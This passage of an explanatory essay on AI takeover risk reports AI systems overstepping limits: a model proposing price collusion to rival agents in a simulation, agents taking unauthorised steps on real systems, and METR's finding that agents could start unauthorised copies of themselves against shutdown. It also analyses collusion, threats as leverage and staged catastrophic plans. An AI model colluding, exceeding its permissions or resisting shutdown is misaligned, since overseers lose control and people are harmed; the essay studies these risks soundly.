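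Agents could also work together, as bank robbers do when one can drive and another can open a safe. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a group of specialised agents may have dangerous abilities that no single member has, so testing them one at a time could miss the danger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that AIs may learn to collude because it benefits them, even if their developers never intended it.

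A small example of this dates from February 2026. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while running a simulated business, had proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". The example shows that an AI can arrive at collusion on its own, but a price cartel requires less agreement than a coup. The sellers all want higher prices, whereas AIs that overthrew their owners would still have to agree on what to do next.

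Copies of one system would find it easiest to collude, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that a system might also collude with improved versions of itself. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) doubts that collusion would spread much further. A person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but societies hardly ever unite against someone who obeys the law. American and Chinese AIs also seem unlikely to collude much with each other.

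The post presents this as a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, but they argue that competition alone could push people aside, without any collusion. The reply works better against a deliberate alliance of AIs, especially because, as Bales points out, people could ally with some AIs against others. But individuals are safe partly because the law protects them and most people have some sympathy for them, and AIs might not have that sympathy for humans.

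An alliance that tried to take over by force would also have to beat organised human opposition. This version of the argument doesn't require a single dominant AI, but it does require a dominant group, which might be large if AIs are as easy to copy as Karnofsky expects. If the alliance won, AIs would gain power and humanity would lose it. The locust version doesn't require a dominant AI or group, but it supports only the claim that humanity could lose power, because a billion agents that had used up the electricity wouldn't be governing anyone.

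### Harm without success

An AI could fail at its own goal and still leave people much worse off, just as a burglar who drops the vase he is stealing leaves the owner without it.

An AI can do harm without achieving its goal, because the goal usually requires a whole plan to work and the harm may require only part of it. Suppose a plan has twenty stages, each with a 90 per cent chance of working, and the third does terrible damage. The AI completes the plan about 12 per cent of the time, but it gets through the third stage about 73 per cent of the time. In roughly six attempts out of ten, it does the damage and then fails to complete the plan.

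This argument assumes that defence is difficult, and that the AI can get hold of something very destructive and has a reason to use it, or at least no strong reason not to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a single superintelligent agent could do immense damage even if people had superintelligences helping them, because it could choose an attack that is hard to stop, such as a contagious and lethal virus. A less capable AI would have fewer such options.

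The damage might also be a by-product of an AI pursuing its goal. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. The argument for it is that people can't specify their values perfectly, that an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to take its surroundings apart for resources, and that people need those surroundings to live. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They assume an AI capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, and leave open how much optimisation it would take to cause a disaster. A weaker AI might poison a river while pursuing a target it never reached, or it might run out of money before it did any harm.

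An AI could do terrible harm without taking control from people for good. The Black Death killed at least a third of the people in Europe, but the survivors and their descendants continued to govern it. To disempower humanity permanently, an AI would have to kill everyone or do damage people could never recover from, which is much harder than causing a catastrophe. A virus that killed nine people in ten would leave about 800 million alive. They would have lost most of what they cared about, but an AI might not be stopping them from rebuilding.

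Smaller disruptions could make recovery harder. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how a series of disruptions might weaken a society until one critical event caused a catastrophe, with no single agent responsible. A hospital, for example, may cope with a power cut or a shortage of nurses but not with both at once. This makes a catastrophe easier to cause, but for people to lose control, it would still have to be one they couldn't undo.

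An AI that depends on human power stations and repair workers would be destroying what keeps it running if it attacked them. That gives a competent AI a good reason to hold back, but it won't stop one that misjudges what it is doing. An AI might also get what it wants by threatening harm without carrying it out. The threat, unlike the harm itself, would give it power over people, but only if they believed it and couldn't disable the AI first.

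### Failed attempts as warnings

Failed attempts by AIs to take power might do harm, but they could also alert people to the danger and show them what to guard against.

In the earlier example of five AIs, each with a 20 per cent chance of taking power, at least one succeeded about two times in three. If they try one after another and people learn enough from each failure to halve the next AI's chance, the probability that at least one succeeds drops to about one in three, and further attempts barely raise it. Warnings can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but they cannot help against the first attempt, which accounts for more than half of the remaining risk.

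Failed attempts by AI to take power would lead to humanity losing power only if they do lasting harm or a later attempt works. An AI that fails and gets caught has gained nothing, and people may end up with more control than before if they notice each failure, understand it and act on it. But they might fix only the mistake that gave the AI away, and the next AI could learn from the failure too.

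In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had taken unauthorised steps on real systems while working on tests they had been assigned. The OpenAI agents had acted together, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

These incidents show that an AI can do unauthorised things because they seem useful for its task, even if it isn't a superintelligence. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of instrumental behaviour, and it requires only the usefulness reading. The incidents don't show that the agents wanted power for anything beyond the task, or that they could have kept control of anything once people set out to stop them.

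METR looked at something close to this second question in February and March 2026, when it assessed AI agents inside four leading companies. Its central finding, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments of themselves, but not the means to make these highly robust against people actively trying to shut them down. Later agents may be harder to stop.

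How much people learn from such incidents depends partly on what companies tell them. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold Security's list of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. The list contained 59 incidents by 30 October 2026. Half of the disclosures came 70 days or more after the incident began. A full account of the root cause was available for only 24 per cent of the incidents, and the exact model and version for only 12 per cent. Manifold sells security for AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its list also can't include failures that nobody noticed or reported.

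According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. The researchers would try to find out what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced them. Without that, a company might block the route an agent used but not address why the agent was looking for one.
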